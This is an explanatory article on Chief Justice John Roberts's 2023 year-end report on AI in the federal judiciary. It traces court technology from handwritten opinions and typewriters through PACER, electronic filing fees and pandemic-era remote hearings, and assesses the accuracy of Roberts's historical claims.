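# John Roberts's 2023 year-end report and its history of technology in the federal courts

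## The 2023 report and Roberts's earlier report on court technology

On 31 December 2023 John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, published his *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. The Chief Justice issues a report on the federal courts each New Year's Eve, and this was Roberts's nineteenth since he took office in 2005, according to U.S. Courts' *Chief Justice Roberts Issues 2023 Year-End Report* (2023). Its subject was artificial intelligence (AI). Roberts first traced the history of office technology in the courts, from the quill pen to the video hearings of the coronavirus pandemic, and then presented AI as the latest development. His 2014 report also discussed court technology, starting with the Supreme Court's pneumatic tubes and then explaining why courts adopt new technology late.

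### What a Year-End Report is

The year-end report is a custom that no statute, regulation or rule requires, as the law professor Steve Vladeck notes in *8. The Chief Justice's Year-End Report*, and nothing in it binds a judge or a litigant. Wasserman (2022), in *Civil Procedure in the Chief Justice's Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, traces it to a speech that Chief Justice Warren Burger gave to the American Bar Association in August 1970. Vladeck dates it from the first formal year-end report, in January 1976. In the 1970 speech, Burger complained that in a "supermarket age" the courts were still using "cracker barrel corner grocer methods and equipment—vintage 1900". In 1978 he moved the report's release to New Year's Eve, and his successors have kept it there.

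Burger and the next Chief Justice, William Rehnquist, wrote their reports largely for Congress and used them to make requests. In his 1997 report, Rehnquist told the Senate to vote on President Clinton's stalled judicial nominees, and Vladeck, in *201. Who is the Chief Justice's Audience?*, thinks the pressure helped some of the nominations advance. Roberts has mostly stopped making requests, a change Vladeck dates to the very short 2009 report. He has added an opening historical story that introduces a single theme for the year. Wasserman's examples include duelling, the Great Hurricane of 1780 and the Black Sox baseball scandal.

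Roberts's year-end reports have no legal force, but they can still influence how judges handle cases. His 2015 report discussed new limits on discovery, the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must give the other evidence. The law professor Adam Steinman objected that Roberts had made the limits sound tighter than they are in the text of the amended rule. Wasserman found that judges have nonetheless cited the report when interpreting the rule, and that one magistrate judge in Florida ordered the parties in a case to read it as a sanction for letting discovery get out of hand.

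That year Roberts used the history of duelling as a reminder of why governments must provide courts. Wasserman thinks the comparison fails. American duellists fought over insults to their honour, for which the law mostly gave no remedy, rather than over land ownership or broken contracts. So by 2023 Roberts had already, at least once, based an argument about court policy partly on history that did not really fit it.

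The Judicial Conference, rather than the Year-End Report, sets policy for the federal courts. Congress created it in 1922 under another name. The Chief Justice presides, according to U.S. Courts' *FAQs*, and the members are the chief judge of each circuit (a division of the federal appeals courts), the chief judge of the Court of International Trade, and one district judge from each regional circuit, elected by the judges of that circuit. The Conference usually meets in March and September. It surveys the business of the courts, suggests ways to make their procedures more uniform and studies how the rules of practice are working. It works through committees, whose members the Chief Justice alone appoints. The law requires him to send Congress an annual report, separate from the Year-End Report, on the Conference's proceedings and its recommendations for legislation.

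### The order of the 2023 report

CNN described the 2023 report as 13 pages long. Vladeck called it a seven-page report in *60. The Chief Justice's Year-End Report ... From 2003*, presumably leaving out the appendix on the courts' workload that Amy Howe describes in *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*.

Roberts began the report with the electrification of rural America, in a paragraph that the legal news site Above the Law reprinted. He wrote that a century earlier, fewer than half of American homes had electricity. Under President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s, federal representatives signed farmers up to electricity co-operatives for $5 each. Crews then cleared the brush, sank the poles and wired the houses to a grid that was not yet live. Roberts presented this as an example of new technology arriving to "dramatically change work and life for the better".

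Roberts then turned to the courts' own technologies. *Roberts on AI and the judiciary*, by the lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick, traces these from typewriters through photocopiers and computers to electronic case files. The Sun Journal's account starts earlier, with the quill pens of 19th-century justices, and continues to the online proceedings of the pandemic. Roberts also thanked the courts' technical staff and admitted to calling the help desk himself.

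Roberts then discussed how AI might help people who cannot afford a lawyer, what had already gone wrong with it, and which Judicial Conference committees would examine its use in litigation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *2024 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2024), he recalled only one point from the 2023 report, that machines will never fully replace judges because judges use discretion.

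### Pneumatic tubes and the case for being late

Roberts's 2014 report had a more comic opening, taken from the Washington Post of 10 November 1893, which had welcomed compressed air as the technology of the future. Banks and department stores had begun sending documents between offices in canisters through tubes, and the Post joked that history might remember the period as "the pneumatic age".

The Supreme Court was slower. Court Technology Bulletin's *Supreme Court of the US Chief Justice Notes Technology in Year-End Report* (2015) includes Roberts's explanation of the Court's tube system. In 1931 the Marshal, a senior officer of the Court, proposed installing tubes in the courtroom for the press. Cass Gilbert, the architect of the Court's new building, hid them behind mahogany desks and beneath the marble floor. The building opened in 1935, and the tubes carried copies of decisions to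 reporters until 1971. By 1968, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court to develop electronic filing system as soon as 2016*, the system had been described as "perhaps the most primitive" in the communications industry.

The Post's article appeared in 1893, 42 years before the Court's new building opened in 1935. By Roberts's account, nobody at the Court proposed tubes for the first 38 of those years, and another four passed between the proposal and the building's opening. The 1893 date is a rough starting point, since an enthusiastic newspaper article shows when tubes were fashionable, not when they were invented. But the delay was long by any measure, and the Court then kept the system for another 36 years.

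As a commentator at Chicago-Kent College of Law reads him, Roberts drew two lessons from this history, that exciting new technology eventually becomes obsolete and that the Court has always been slow to adopt it. He defended this slowness, writing that courts "will often choose to be late to the harvest of American ingenuity", a line quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Court moving to electronic filing*. He gave four main reasons, some stronger than others.

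Roberts first argued that because courts are neutral arbiters of disputes, they should adopt only those innovations that help them decide cases fairly and efficiently. This is a sensible test for choosing between technologies, but it does not explain why one that passes should arrive late. The electronic filing system he was announcing for the Supreme Court surely passed.

Roberts next argued that courts, unlike businesses, cannot choose to serve "only the most technically-capable or well-equipped segments of the public". *Improving access*, a commentary, quotes this remark with some bewilderment, since the Court itself had room for only about 50 members of the public at its arguments. People without computers must still be able to file on paper, and Roberts planned to let litigants without lawyers keep doing so, with the Court's staff scanning their documents. Their need is a reason to keep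 paper filing, but a much weaker reason to hold back electronic filing for everyone else.

Roberts's argument about security was stronger. Court files often hold confidential information, and he worried about hackers at home and abroad, whose motives ranged from "fishing for secrets to discrediting the government", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Supreme Court moving to electronic filing* (2015). In *A New Year For Technology at the Supreme Court*, the law professor Eric Segall (2015) complained that Roberts had hinted at a special danger to the Supreme Court without explaining it. That complaint seems fair about the Supreme Court, but the confidential material in court files is enough to explain the danger to the courts as a whole.

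The fourth reason was that the federal judiciary is decentralised, so any change requires long consultation with judges, staff and lawyers around the country. Electronic filing does not fit this explanation, because the lower courts, which are spread around the country, had been using it since 2001, while the Supreme Court, which sits in one building, hoped to have it in 2016.

In the earlier report, Roberts conceded that some court practices are as archaic as they look, but he thought others rest on traditions with an "intangible wisdom". He ended with the bronze tortoises at the foot of the Court's lampposts and the fable in which the tortoise beats the hare. That report defended the courts' lateness in adopting technology, whereas the 2023 report describes a farmhouse waiting for electricity.

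### Cameras in 2014, ethics in 2023

Critics made a similar complaint about both reports, saying that Roberts had told a story about old machines when he should have addressed a harder issue.

Roberts's 2014 report drew criticism for not mentioning cameras, which the Supreme Court bars from its arguments, both still and video. Segall estimated that a quarter of the report was about pneumatic tubing, and noted that none of it was about cameras. CBS News' *Supreme Court creating electronic case filing system* also noted the omission. Within days, so did Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, the senior senators of each party on the Judiciary Committee. Gabe Roth of Fix the Court (2014), a group that campaigns for openness at the Court, accused Roberts of paying "lip service" to transparency. When the next report opened with duelling, Roth complained in Fix the Court's *Statement on Chief Justice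 Roberts' Year-End Report* (2015) that Roberts had told tales about outdated conventions two years running.

Some readers thought Roberts was talking about cameras without naming them. He had written that courts would always be prudent about "the next big thing", and Liptak (2015), in the New York Times, observed that some of his reasoning seemed to apply to the ban on television too. The Chicago-Kent commentator thought his position had softened from a flat no to something like "not quite yet".

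If Roberts did mean it as an answer on cameras, it was a poor one. The usual arguments against cameras, according to *Cameras in the Supreme Court* (Bomboy, 2015), are that justices and lawyers would play to the audience, that the media would clip the footage misleadingly, and that proceedings would become more political. None of these arguments concerns new technology, hackers or people without computers. Bomboy's history of the Court's sound recordings is a better guide than the tubes. The Court began taping its arguments in October 1955 but did not give the general public unrestricted access to the tapes until 1993, so for 38 years it limited the public's use of a technology it already had in the courtroom. The tubes were there to get news out of the courtroom faster, which makes them an odd choice of story for a report that doesn't discuss cameras.

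Ethics was the harder subject in 2023. News organisations had reported that some justices accepted luxury travel from billionaire friends without disclosing it, and in November the Court had adopted its first formal code of conduct. The Sun Journal noted that Roberts mentioned neither. Outlets with very different politics also noted the omission. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *John Roberts warns AI will 'transform' Supreme Court* went on to say that he had ignored ethics. *John Roberts Thinks Judges Like Him Are Too Important to Be Replaced* (Mystal, 2024), a column in the left-wing magazine The Nation, compared the yearly reports to a long-winded holiday card. Joe Patrice of Above the Law quoted a paragraph on typewriters and law clerks and asked whether any citizen wanted to read it in an annual report on the judiciary. Vladeck found the report a delightful read that went out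 of its way to avoid headlines.

Roberts wrote in the report that he uses it each year to address "a major issue relevant to the whole federal court system". AI was a fair choice by that standard because it will reach every courtroom in the country, while the new code applied only to the nine justices, and other federal judges already had one.

But the standard does not explain everything he left out. Patrice's list of missing subjects included threats against federal judges and the practice of shopping for a friendly court, and both concern far more than the Supreme Court. Cameras would have met the standard in 2014, because most other federal courts barred them too. Roberts also has not always kept to the standard. His 2011 report discussed whether the justices should adopt the ethics code that binds other federal judges, as Fix the Court's *Chief Justice Roberts Leaves His Critics Hanging,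 Again* (2015) notes.

Roberts has also used a historical opening to lead into a hard subject. He began the 2024 report with George III's 1761 decree that colonial judges would serve at the pleasure of the Crown, and by the fifth page he was writing about violence against judges, intimidation, disinformation and threats to defy court rulings. In the latest report, for 2025, he chose Thomas Paine and the Declaration of Independence. This time Vladeck complained that Roberts had not even alluded to the executive branch's attacks on judges that year.

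## Writing and copying court papers, from quill pens to personal computers

Before typewriters, Supreme Court opinions went to the printer handwritten, and the printer could not always read them. In the 1880s the Attorney General apparently argued that a justice should not have to write out his decisions "with his own hand". He added that the cost of correcting printing errors caused by bad manuscripts would alone pay for clerks who could write legibly. Clare Cushman (2016) tells this story in *Fountain Pens and Typewriters*, her history of the Court's early clerks. Her article is the best source for checking this part of Roberts's 2023 report because it contains both stories he told about clerks.

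Roberts used the quill to symbolize the age of handwriting. He wrote that the days were gone when "the quill pen alone was sufficient to maintain a docket" (quoted in Nextgov's *Roberts*, 2024). A docket is a court's running list of everything filed and decided in a case. For much of the period, though, the pen was probably steel. According to a New York Courts history of the office that edits and publishes the state's decisions, the steel pen was the common writing instrument throughout the 1800s, until the fountain pen replaced it in the early 1900s. That was a state office, and some justices in Washington may well have kept their quills.

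### The typewriter and the clerk

In a passage that Above the Law reprinted, Roberts dated the change to the Sholes and Glidden Type Writer, which was "first manufactured in 1873" and soon became famous as the Remington. Manufacturing did begin that year, but the typewriter reached the American market in 1874, according to New York Courts, and the first model printed only capital letters. Even so, anyone could read the typed pages, and with carbon paper a typist could make several copies at once.

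It is less clear when the Supreme Court began using typewriters. Justice Horace Gray hired the Court's first law clerk in 1882 and paid him with his own money (Oldfather and Peppers, 2015, *Judicial Assistants or Junior Judges?*). In 1886 Congress provided $1,000 a year for each justice to employ a "stenographic clerk", who could take dictation in shorthand. Typewriters had been on sale for 12 years by then, but the clerks may have written up their shorthand with a pen.

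The evidence is firmer by 1905, when Justice David Brewer called the clerk "simply a typewriter, a fountain pen" for the judge's use. So the gap was probably 31 years at most, and perhaps much less. Other courts were not obviously faster. New York Courts doubts that the state's reporting office used typewriters before 1895, because few people were then comfortable with "mechanical writing". In New Jersey, Mahlon Pitney, who later joined the Supreme Court, had a secretary typing his opinions when he became a state judge in 1901.

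Roberts wrote that Brewer had put his remark "somewhat ungenerously", and quoted it accurately except for omitting "simply". The remark may have been a little less rude than it sounds now, because "typewriter" could then also mean a typist. Cushman quotes a man with four degrees who applied to clerk for Justice Willis Van Devanter in 1912 and described himself as "a competent stenographer and typewriter". That second meaning does not soften Brewer's reference to a fountain pen. Roberts also wrote that Brewer was speaking of his "law clerk", a title that Congress did not fund until 1919.

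Cushman finds that most justices between 1886 and 1940 used their clerks much as Brewer did. A clerk took dictation, typed it up, cut and pasted the revisions, proofread, checked citations and hurried the finished opinion to the print shop. He also ran the justice's errands and paid his bills. Until the Court's own building opened in 1935, he usually did all this in the justice's home. Not every chambers worked this way. Gray's clerks discussed the record of each case with him and debated the legal issues before the lawyers argued it.

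Roberts's second story shows that shorthand mattered more than legal ability in such a job. He wrote that at least one otherwise well-qualified clerk had lost his position for "lack of stenographic knowledge". The clerk was Leonard Zeisler, who had graduated from the University of Chicago's law school with highest honours and practised for six years in his father's firm. Chief Justice Edward White hired him from the Justice Department on 1 August 1918 but soon decided that he "could not use" him. White replaced him with John Byrne, who had filled Zeisler's old post at the department. Zeisler got the post back, on the understanding that he would give it up to Byrne if White didn't want Byrne either.

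The story is true, but Zeisler did not suffer much. The Justice Department later raised his salary to $4,000, twice what the Court paid its clerks.

### What the Dictaphone did not change

A Dictaphone recorded speech on a wax cylinder, so a judge could dictate alone and a typist who didn't know shorthand could play the recording back later. Roberts wrote that clerks had to take dictation "until the invention of the Dictaphone", and in the same sentence mentioned the clerk who lost his job.

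The dates don't fit, because the Columbia Graphophone Company registered the Dictaphone name in 1907, 11 years before White dismissed Zeisler, and other makes of dictating machine were older still. The practice also didn't end with him. Justice John Clarke, who served from 1916 to 1922, liked to write a rough draft in longhand and then revise it while dictating a second draft to his clerk.

Money for more staff did not immediately free the justices' clerks from typing. In 1920 Congress allowed each justice both a law clerk, at $3,600 a year, and a stenographic clerk, at up to $2,000. Most of the stenographic clerks promptly resigned and returned the next day as law clerks at the higher salary. Many justices continued to employ only one assistant, who presumably still did the typing.

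Justice Louis Brandeis spared his clerks the typing in a different way. He had no stenographer and sent his drafts to the Court's printer by messenger, while other justices had a clerk or secretary type an opinion before it went to the printer. Brandeis's clerks suspected that he had arranged for the printer to get the stenographer's money. Sending drafts straight to the printer left his clerks free to do legal research, a change Roberts credited to the Dictaphone.

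Women took over most clerks' dictation and typing in the 1940s. By then women held most secretarial jobs in the federal government, and such work "had come to seem degrading" for men, according to Cushman, quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court stenographers*. The men who stayed in these posts earned more than women in similar ones. Many of the earlier clerks had studied law at night and used the job as a step towards a legal career, but most of the women who replaced them did not have that route. One exception was Alice O'Donnell, who became a secretary to Justice Tom Clark in 1949, earned a law degree at night school in 1954 and eventually supervised his chambers.

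The Supreme Court's clerks stopped taking dictation mainly because the Court hired other people to do it, though dictating machines may have helped some judges.

### A handwritten docket in 1962

The lower courts kept some records by hand for much longer. Michael Kunz joined the staff of the federal trial court in Philadelphia in 1962, 88 years after the typewriter went on sale. One of his first assignments was to type up a 36-page handwritten docket because the case was being appealed to the Supreme Court, according to U.S. Courts' *25 Years Later, PACER, Electronic Filing Continue to Change Courts* (2013).

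The court must have had typewriters, because Kunz's job was to produce a typed copy. Staff kept dockets in books, adding a line whenever something happened in a case. They probably wrote by hand because a typewriter is a poor tool for adding one line to a book. Opinions were finished and sent out, so typing them made things easier for every later reader. A docket mostly stayed in the office, and typing it was worth the labour only when another court needed to read it.

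Kunz's docket complicates Roberts's remark about the quill, because it was still kept with a pen of some kind in Philadelphia in 1962. But it is only one docket from one court, so it can't show how common handwriting still was.

Roberts described the judiciary as generally averse to change, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI latest technological frontier impacting judiciary*, but the delay between the typewriter's invention and its arrival in court depended a great deal on the document. Brewer's remark and Kunz's assignment were 57 years apart.

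### Copiers, word processors and typesetting

The dates of the next machines are much less certain. Butterick's commentary lists them in the same order as Roberts but gives no years for the photocopier, Justice Lewis Powell's "rented Wang computer" or the Supreme Court's Atex system.

The photocopier replaced carbon paper and retyping. A typist with carbon paper had to decide in advance how many copies to make, and the lower sheets came out faint. Xerox introduced the first successful copier for ordinary paper in 1959. After that, anyone could copy a finished page, including one somebody else had written. This mattered a lot in courts, where several judges and their clerks need to read the same papers at once.

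Wang Laboratories made word processors, which were computers built mainly for writing and editing documents. Its well-known model with a screen went on sale in 1976. The clerks of Brewer's time revised an opinion with scissors and paste, and then someone had to type a clean copy. With a word processor, a secretary could correct or move a paragraph and reprint the whole document.

Powell took his seat in January 1972 and retired in June 1987, according to Washington and Lee University's *A Guide to the Lewis F. Powell Jr. Papers, 1921-1998* (2002). If he rented the screen model for his work as a sitting justice, he did so within 11 years of its launch, compared with up to 31 years for the typewriter. He was a likely person to try one, because he had a career-long interest in how law firms were run and had chaired the American Bar Association committee that produced its first handbook on the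 subject. The machine was rented, and Roberts linked it to one justice, which suggests a private experiment more than a decision by the Court.

The Atex system served the Court more widely. Atex, a Massachusetts company, built computer systems for newspapers. Reporters and editors worked at terminals connected to a shared computer, which stored their text and could send it on for typesetting. The Court had a similar need, because it writes opinions, revises them repeatedly and then prints them. Previously, a clerk typed the opinion, someone carried it to the print shop, and a printer set every word again. With a shared system, the Court could print from the text a secretary had typed. That would have removed a round of copying and the errors it introduced, which was more or less what the Attorney General had wanted in the 1880s.

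Roberts also mentioned an earlier, failed attempt to mechanise typesetting. In the nineteenth century a compositor set a page by picking metal letters out of a case one at a time and spacing them to fill each line. After printing, he put them all back. James Paige, an inventor in Hartford, Connecticut, tried to build a machine that did the whole job. His Paige Compositor had about 18,000 parts and was impressive when it worked, but it often broke down and Paige kept improving it. Mark Twain invested a fortune in the machine and lost it.

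The rival Linotype, in commercial use from 1886, avoided much of the difficulty by casting each line as a fresh piece of metal. The printer could melt the line down afterwards, so there were no letters to put back. Butterick notes that the Compositor is the only failed technology in Roberts's history, and that the Supreme Court doesn't appear to have owned one.

### The Altair and the personal computer

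In a passage reprinted by Daily Kos, Roberts wrote that the typewriter era "lasted a century" and that the Altair then appeared "on cue, fifty years ago". He added that many historians consider the Altair the first personal computer. The two figures agree, since a century from 1873 leads to 1973, fifty years before the report.

The Altair 8800 came out in January 1975, when the magazine Popular Electronics put it on its cover, so it was not quite 49 years old when Roberts published his report. "Fifty years" is a fair rounding for a speech or an essay. "On cue" is harder to defend, because the Altair came out more than a year too late to make the century exact.

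More importantly, the Altair was poorly suited to writing. Its maker sold it mostly as a kit for hobbyists. The basic version had no keyboard or screen, so its owner entered instructions by flipping switches and read the results from a row of lights. Its memory held 256 characters, fewer than the paragraph in which Roberts described it. Although the Altair matters more in the history of computing, Powell's Wang is much more relevant to a history of court papers.

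The basic Altair likewise could not have been used to draft an opinion, so the number of years between its release and the first personal computer in a courthouse would not measure how slow the courts were. Personal computers that could do office work spread in the following decade, and national sales tripled between 1987 and 1989, according to U.S. Courts. Federal courts still kept their case documents on paper in those years.

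When used to prepare court papers, the personal computer handled words that a person had composed, as earlier tools had. Pens and typewriters recorded those words on paper, the Dictaphone recorded them as sound, and the photocopier reproduced them. Word processors and typesetting systems stored them and arranged them on the page.

Judges did not always draft their own opinions. One of Justice Pierce Butler's clerks said that he wrote "first drafts of many opinions", and that they often needed few changes. Charles Evans Hughes, who first joined the Court in 1910, remembered his colleagues occasionally discussing whether to hire experienced law clerks in addition to their secretaries. Some objected that people might think the clerks were writing the opinions.

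## Electronic filing, PACER and remote hearings

In the late 1980s, anyone who wanted to read the papers in a federal case had to go to the courthouse or send someone. Law firms sent couriers, who queued in the clerks' offices every day to look through the files. In September 1988 the Judicial Conference approved a way to get some of this information by telephone, under the name Public Access to Court Electronic Records (PACER).

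### Dialling in to the docket

An early PACER user needed a computer and a modem, which sent data over an ordinary phone line. U.S. Courts describes modems with rubber cups that held the telephone receiver. The user dialled in to see the docket and a short summary of the case. The docket might list a new motion, but someone still had to visit the courthouse to read it.

Even so, the docket was enough for many callers. Michael Kunz had typed up the handwritten docket at the court in Philadelphia in 1962 and later ran its clerk's office. He remembered someone asking him why the office phones had stopped ringing.

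The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, started trials of PACER in several courts in 1989, according to the judiciary's *Chronology of the Federal Judiciary's Electronic Public Access (EPA) Program*. In 1990 Congress told the Judicial Conference to set reasonable fees and put the money into a fund for information technology projects. Users first paid $1 a minute, so a slow connection cost them more. In 1998 PACER gained a web version, which charged by the page and could supply the documents themselves.

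The *Chronology* gives the fees up to 2005, and U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026) gives the later ones. The price of a document is capped at the fee for 30 pages, but the cap has never covered transcripts.

| From | Price | Most a user pays for one document |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1 a minute | no documents online |
| 1995 | 75 cents a minute | no documents online |
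| 1996 | 60 cents a minute | no documents online |
| 1998 | 7 cents a page | $2.10, from 2002 |
| 2005 | 8 cents a page | $2.40 |
| 2012 | 10 cents a page | $3.00 |
| January 2027 | 12 cents a page | $3.60 |

The courts currently waive the bill of anyone who runs up $30 or less in a quarter, and in January the limit rises to $40. At 10 cents a page, $30 covers 300 pages, and at 12 cents, $40 will cover 333, so light users will get slightly more pages free. But anyone who exceeds the limit pays for the whole quarter's use, not just the excess, according to *Facts About PACER and CM/ECF* by Free Law Project, a non-profit that campaigns for free access to court records.

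### One filing, on paper and online

PACER lets people read court records. Lawyers file documents through a separate system, Case Management/Electronic Case Files (CM/ECF), which courts also use to manage their cases.

Before CM/ECF, a lawyer who wanted to oppose a motion printed the document and made copies for everyone else in the case. A courier took the original to the clerk's office before it closed. A clerk stamped it with the date, put it in the file and recorded it on the docket. The lawyer mailed the other copies, and the other side might not see them for days. Anyone else who wanted to read the document sent a runner to the courthouse and paid for photocopies.

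To file a document in CM/ECF, a lawyer logs in, picks the case and document type, uploads the file and pays any filing fee. Lawyers can file until midnight. The system adds the entry to the docket and emails the other lawyers, who each get one free look at the document within 15 days. It also works out deadlines for motions, according to U.S. Courts, and passes information to the judge and court staff. The clerk's office, which used to stamp and file the paper, now checks that the entry is accurate. Everyone else can buy the document through PACER within minutes.

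In 1997, the federal trial court for northern Ohio became one of the first to try electronic filing. Dennis Rose, a Cleveland lawyer who helped write the court's local rules, said the early guidelines were forgiving because lawyers feared a judge would reprimand them if a document got lost and a filing came in late. The judiciary dates CM/ECF itself to early 2001. By 2002, 11 of the 94 district courts and 40 of the 90 bankruptcy courts used electronic filing, and by 2007 nearly every federal court did.

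The bankruptcy courts were also early users of PACER. They may have had more to gain, since a single bankruptcy can involve hundreds of creditors who all need notice. The share of district courts using electronic filing rose from about one in eight to nearly all in five years. That was quick for a judiciary that Roberts described in 2014 as slow partly because it is decentralised.

### Whose efficiency?

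Roberts's 2023 report described a "seismic shift in efficiency", and for the people who handle cases, he was probably right. The couriers stopped queuing. Kunz's court has taken in more than 100,000 asbestos cases since 1991, and he thought the caseload would quickly have overwhelmed his staff without the two systems. Stephen Funk, a lawyer in Akron, liked being able to send a document to everyone in a case at once. Both were quoted in an article that the judiciary published for PACER's 25th anniversary, which includes no figures for the hours or money saved.

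The complaints come mostly from people who want to read court files but aren't part of the case. In *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, written for Free Law Project, Reitman (2026) objects that PACER charges for searches as well as documents. A search that finds nothing costs as much as a page. Search charges have no cap, and she says one research session can easily cost more than $100. She worries about legal aid groups, journalists and researchers, who use PACER too much to qualify for the waiver and have no client to bill.

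In 2015, 63% of PACER users paid nothing, and the programme's director has said that 1% of users produce 75% of the revenue. The Justice Department, one of the large customers, paid the federal courts $5.6 million in 2023 to read their records.

The two sides disagree about what PACER costs because they count different things. In 2017 two expert witnesses, one of them Free Law Project's director, put the cost of serving all of PACER's data at $227,399.84 a year, or 0.16% of PACER's revenue. Reason's *Federal courts are running a surplus charging for public records* (2026) puts the operating costs at about $3 million. The judiciary collects about $147 million a year in fees and says they pay for the whole case management system.

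The E-Government Act of 2002 lets the courts charge for electronic access "only to the extent necessary". PACER users brought a class action over the fees. A judge approved a $125 million settlement in 2024, and an appeals court upheld it in March 2026. CM/ECF is worth funding, but it is odd to make readers pay so much of the cost when judges, court staff and litigants depend on the system far more.

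People can read the records for free on a terminal at the courthouse. Those who can't afford the fees therefore still have to make the trip that PACER was meant to save them in 1988.

PACER's design also draws criticism. In 2021 Senator Dick Durbin called its search function "torturous" and complained that filings were not uniform across courts. Judicial opinions are supposed to be free, but they are free only when a court labels them as opinions, which courts do very inconsistently. Free Law Project found that the Southern District of New York, which it calls the busiest court in the country, had about a tenth as many labelled opinions as the Central District of California.

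### Replacing CM/ECF

Security is the most serious complaint, and the judiciary largely accepts it. In 2021 the courts quickly added protections after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached many organisations through software they all used. Reason says two serious data breaches prompted the current plan to replace the system. The judiciary calls CM/ECF outdated and says cybersecurity concerns led it to speed up the work.

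In 2014, Roberts cited the danger of hackers to explain why courts adopt technology late. CM/ECF suggests that a court can also become less secure by keeping a system too long. An official said in 2013 that the courts were already modernising both systems, and Roberts mentioned a "next generation" version the following year.

The replacement is under way but far from finished. In June 2026 the judiciary said it would start storing documents, particularly sensitive ones, in a secure cloud system that year. It plans to introduce the new case management system in the district courts through 2027, and to have the systems for all civil and criminal cases in the cloud by the end of that year. It expects the project to cost $700 million to $800 million over six years, ending in fiscal year 2030.

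The higher PACER fee is meant to help pay for this and will last five years. U.S. Courts' *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026), a notice sent on 3 December, confirmed the start date. If PACER use stays the same, an extra 20% on $147 million would raise roughly $29 million a year. Over five years that would cover about a fifth of the project, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere, including the fees the courts already collect.

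Some members of Congress want to drop the fees instead. In 2020, the House passed the Open Courts Act, which would have made PACER free, but the Senate did not. Senators John Kennedy and Ron Wyden reintroduced it on 2 June 2026 as *S. 4667* (U.S. Senate, 2026), just over three weeks before the judiciary announced the increase.

A separate attack in October 2026 hit the contractor BAE Systems and disrupted the centre that produces and sends notices for every federal bankruptcy court, according to U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations* (2026). BAE Systems runs that centre, so the incident is not evidence of a new breach of CM/ECF.

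### The Supreme Court's own system

The Supreme Court never joined PACER. In his 2014 report, Roberts promised that the Court would have its own electronic filing system "as soon as 2016". The system started on 13 November 2017, 20 years after the trial in Ohio.

Even then, electronic filing at the Supreme Court only supplemented paper. *Supreme Court Electronic Filing System* (2017), a notice from the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, said that paper would remain the official form of filing. According to Proskauer's *The Supreme Court Enters the Digital Age*, lawyers still had to send 40 printed booklets of each brief, and now also a copy on letter paper in case the clerk's office needed to scan it. Whether a filing was on time also depended on the paper copy. The system therefore slightly increased lawyers' work at first.

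The Supreme Court gave the public much better access to electronic filings than the lower federal courts did. FOX6's *U.S. Supreme Court to begin electronic filing in November* (2017) reported that the Court planned to make virtually all new filings free to read, including those from prisoners and others without lawyers. Roberts had promised this in 2014, and the Court kept the promise. Free access is easier for the Court to provide because it handles far fewer documents than the lower courts. Still, it was the last federal court to adopt electronic filing, so its better access is perhaps the best example Roberts has for his comparison of the courts to a tortoise.

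### Hearings by video and telephone

In a passage that The Indiana Lawyer quotes, Roberts wrote that when the pandemic began, courts "immediately shifted from in-person to remote hearings in civil cases" and that many criminal proceedings moved online under the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020. He added that key innovations, at first temporary, "have now become permanent features of the legal landscape".

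Remote hearings in criminal cases needed a new law because the ordinary rules generally require a defendant to be in the courtroom for a felony plea or sentencing. The CARES Act let courts hold many criminal proceedings by video, or by telephone if video was not reasonably available. The defendant had to agree after talking to a lawyer. For a remote felony plea or sentencing, the judge also had to find specific reasons why waiting would seriously harm the interests of justice.

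Those powers were due to end 30 days after the national emergency. The emergency ended on 10 April 2023, so the powers lapsed on 10 May, more than seven months before Roberts published his report. Felony pleas and sentencings went back to the courtroom. Judges can still hold a defendant's first appearance by video if the defendant consents, as they could before the pandemic.

Judges did not need the CARES Act to hold civil hearings by video, and many continued to hold short ones that way after the courthouses reopened. During the pandemic, the Judicial Conference relaxed its ban on broadcasting so that the public could listen in. In September 2023 it adopted a narrower permanent rule, which allows a judge in a civil or bankruptcy case to let the public listen live to a hearing that is not a trial, as long as no witness is testifying.

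Roberts's statement is therefore true of civil hearings but not of the criminal powers he mentioned one sentence earlier. He did qualify it, writing only of "key" innovations and of gains that do not undercut constitutional rights. But he did not say in the quoted passage that Congress's main change to criminal hearings had already expired.

### How oral argument changed

In May 2020 the Supreme Court began hearing arguments by telephone conference call and let the public listen live. Nobody could see who was about to speak, so the justices asked their questions one at a time, in order of seniority.

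The justices returned to the courtroom in October 2021 and kept part of this arrangement. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts Hybrid Argument Format for New Term* (2021) quotes the Court's guide for lawyers. Under the guide, the old open questioning resumed, but each justice could also question a lawyer individually once the lawyer's time ran out. The Court also kept the live audio, which had been a large change to make in a few weeks, since it had restricted public use of its argument tapes until 1993.

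Speaking at Rice University in Houston in March 2026, Roberts recalled remote arguments that at times put nine justices and several lawyers "on a single screen", according to the university's *Inside the court*. The format was cumbersome, so the Court adopted a more structured one in which each lawyer gets five uninterrupted minutes before questions begin. It replaced a "rough and tumble" style in which interruptions often made arguments run over.

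Several of these details are wrong. The arguments took place by telephone, without video. The uninterrupted time is two minutes, and it predates the pandemic. CNN (2019) reported the rule just before it took effect in October 2019. The justices also still ask questions in no set order, with a round of individual questions added afterward. The university mostly paraphrased Roberts, so some of the mistakes may be its writer's rather than his.

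The point about length matters most, because the new format has made arguments longer. In material on the new rules, the Supreme Court Historical Society warned that arguments might now last more than an hour. According to Elliott's *Chief Justice Deflects Criticism of SCOTUS at Texas Appearance* (2026), Roberts complained at Rice that argument time had "ballooned", often to about two hours instead of one. Two hours may be a little high as a typical figure. Adam Feldman, who analyses data on the Court, says in Michigan Public's *Supersized arguments at the Supreme Court are testing the patience of justices* (2026) that many arguments last 90 minutes or longer.

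Longer arguments have had some benefits. Justice Clarence Thomas, who rarely spoke before the pandemic, now asks the first question, and many lawyers are glad to hear from him. But the law professor Tonja Jacobi, who had found that male justices and lawyers routinely interrupted the women on the Court, says the rate of interruption is no better now.

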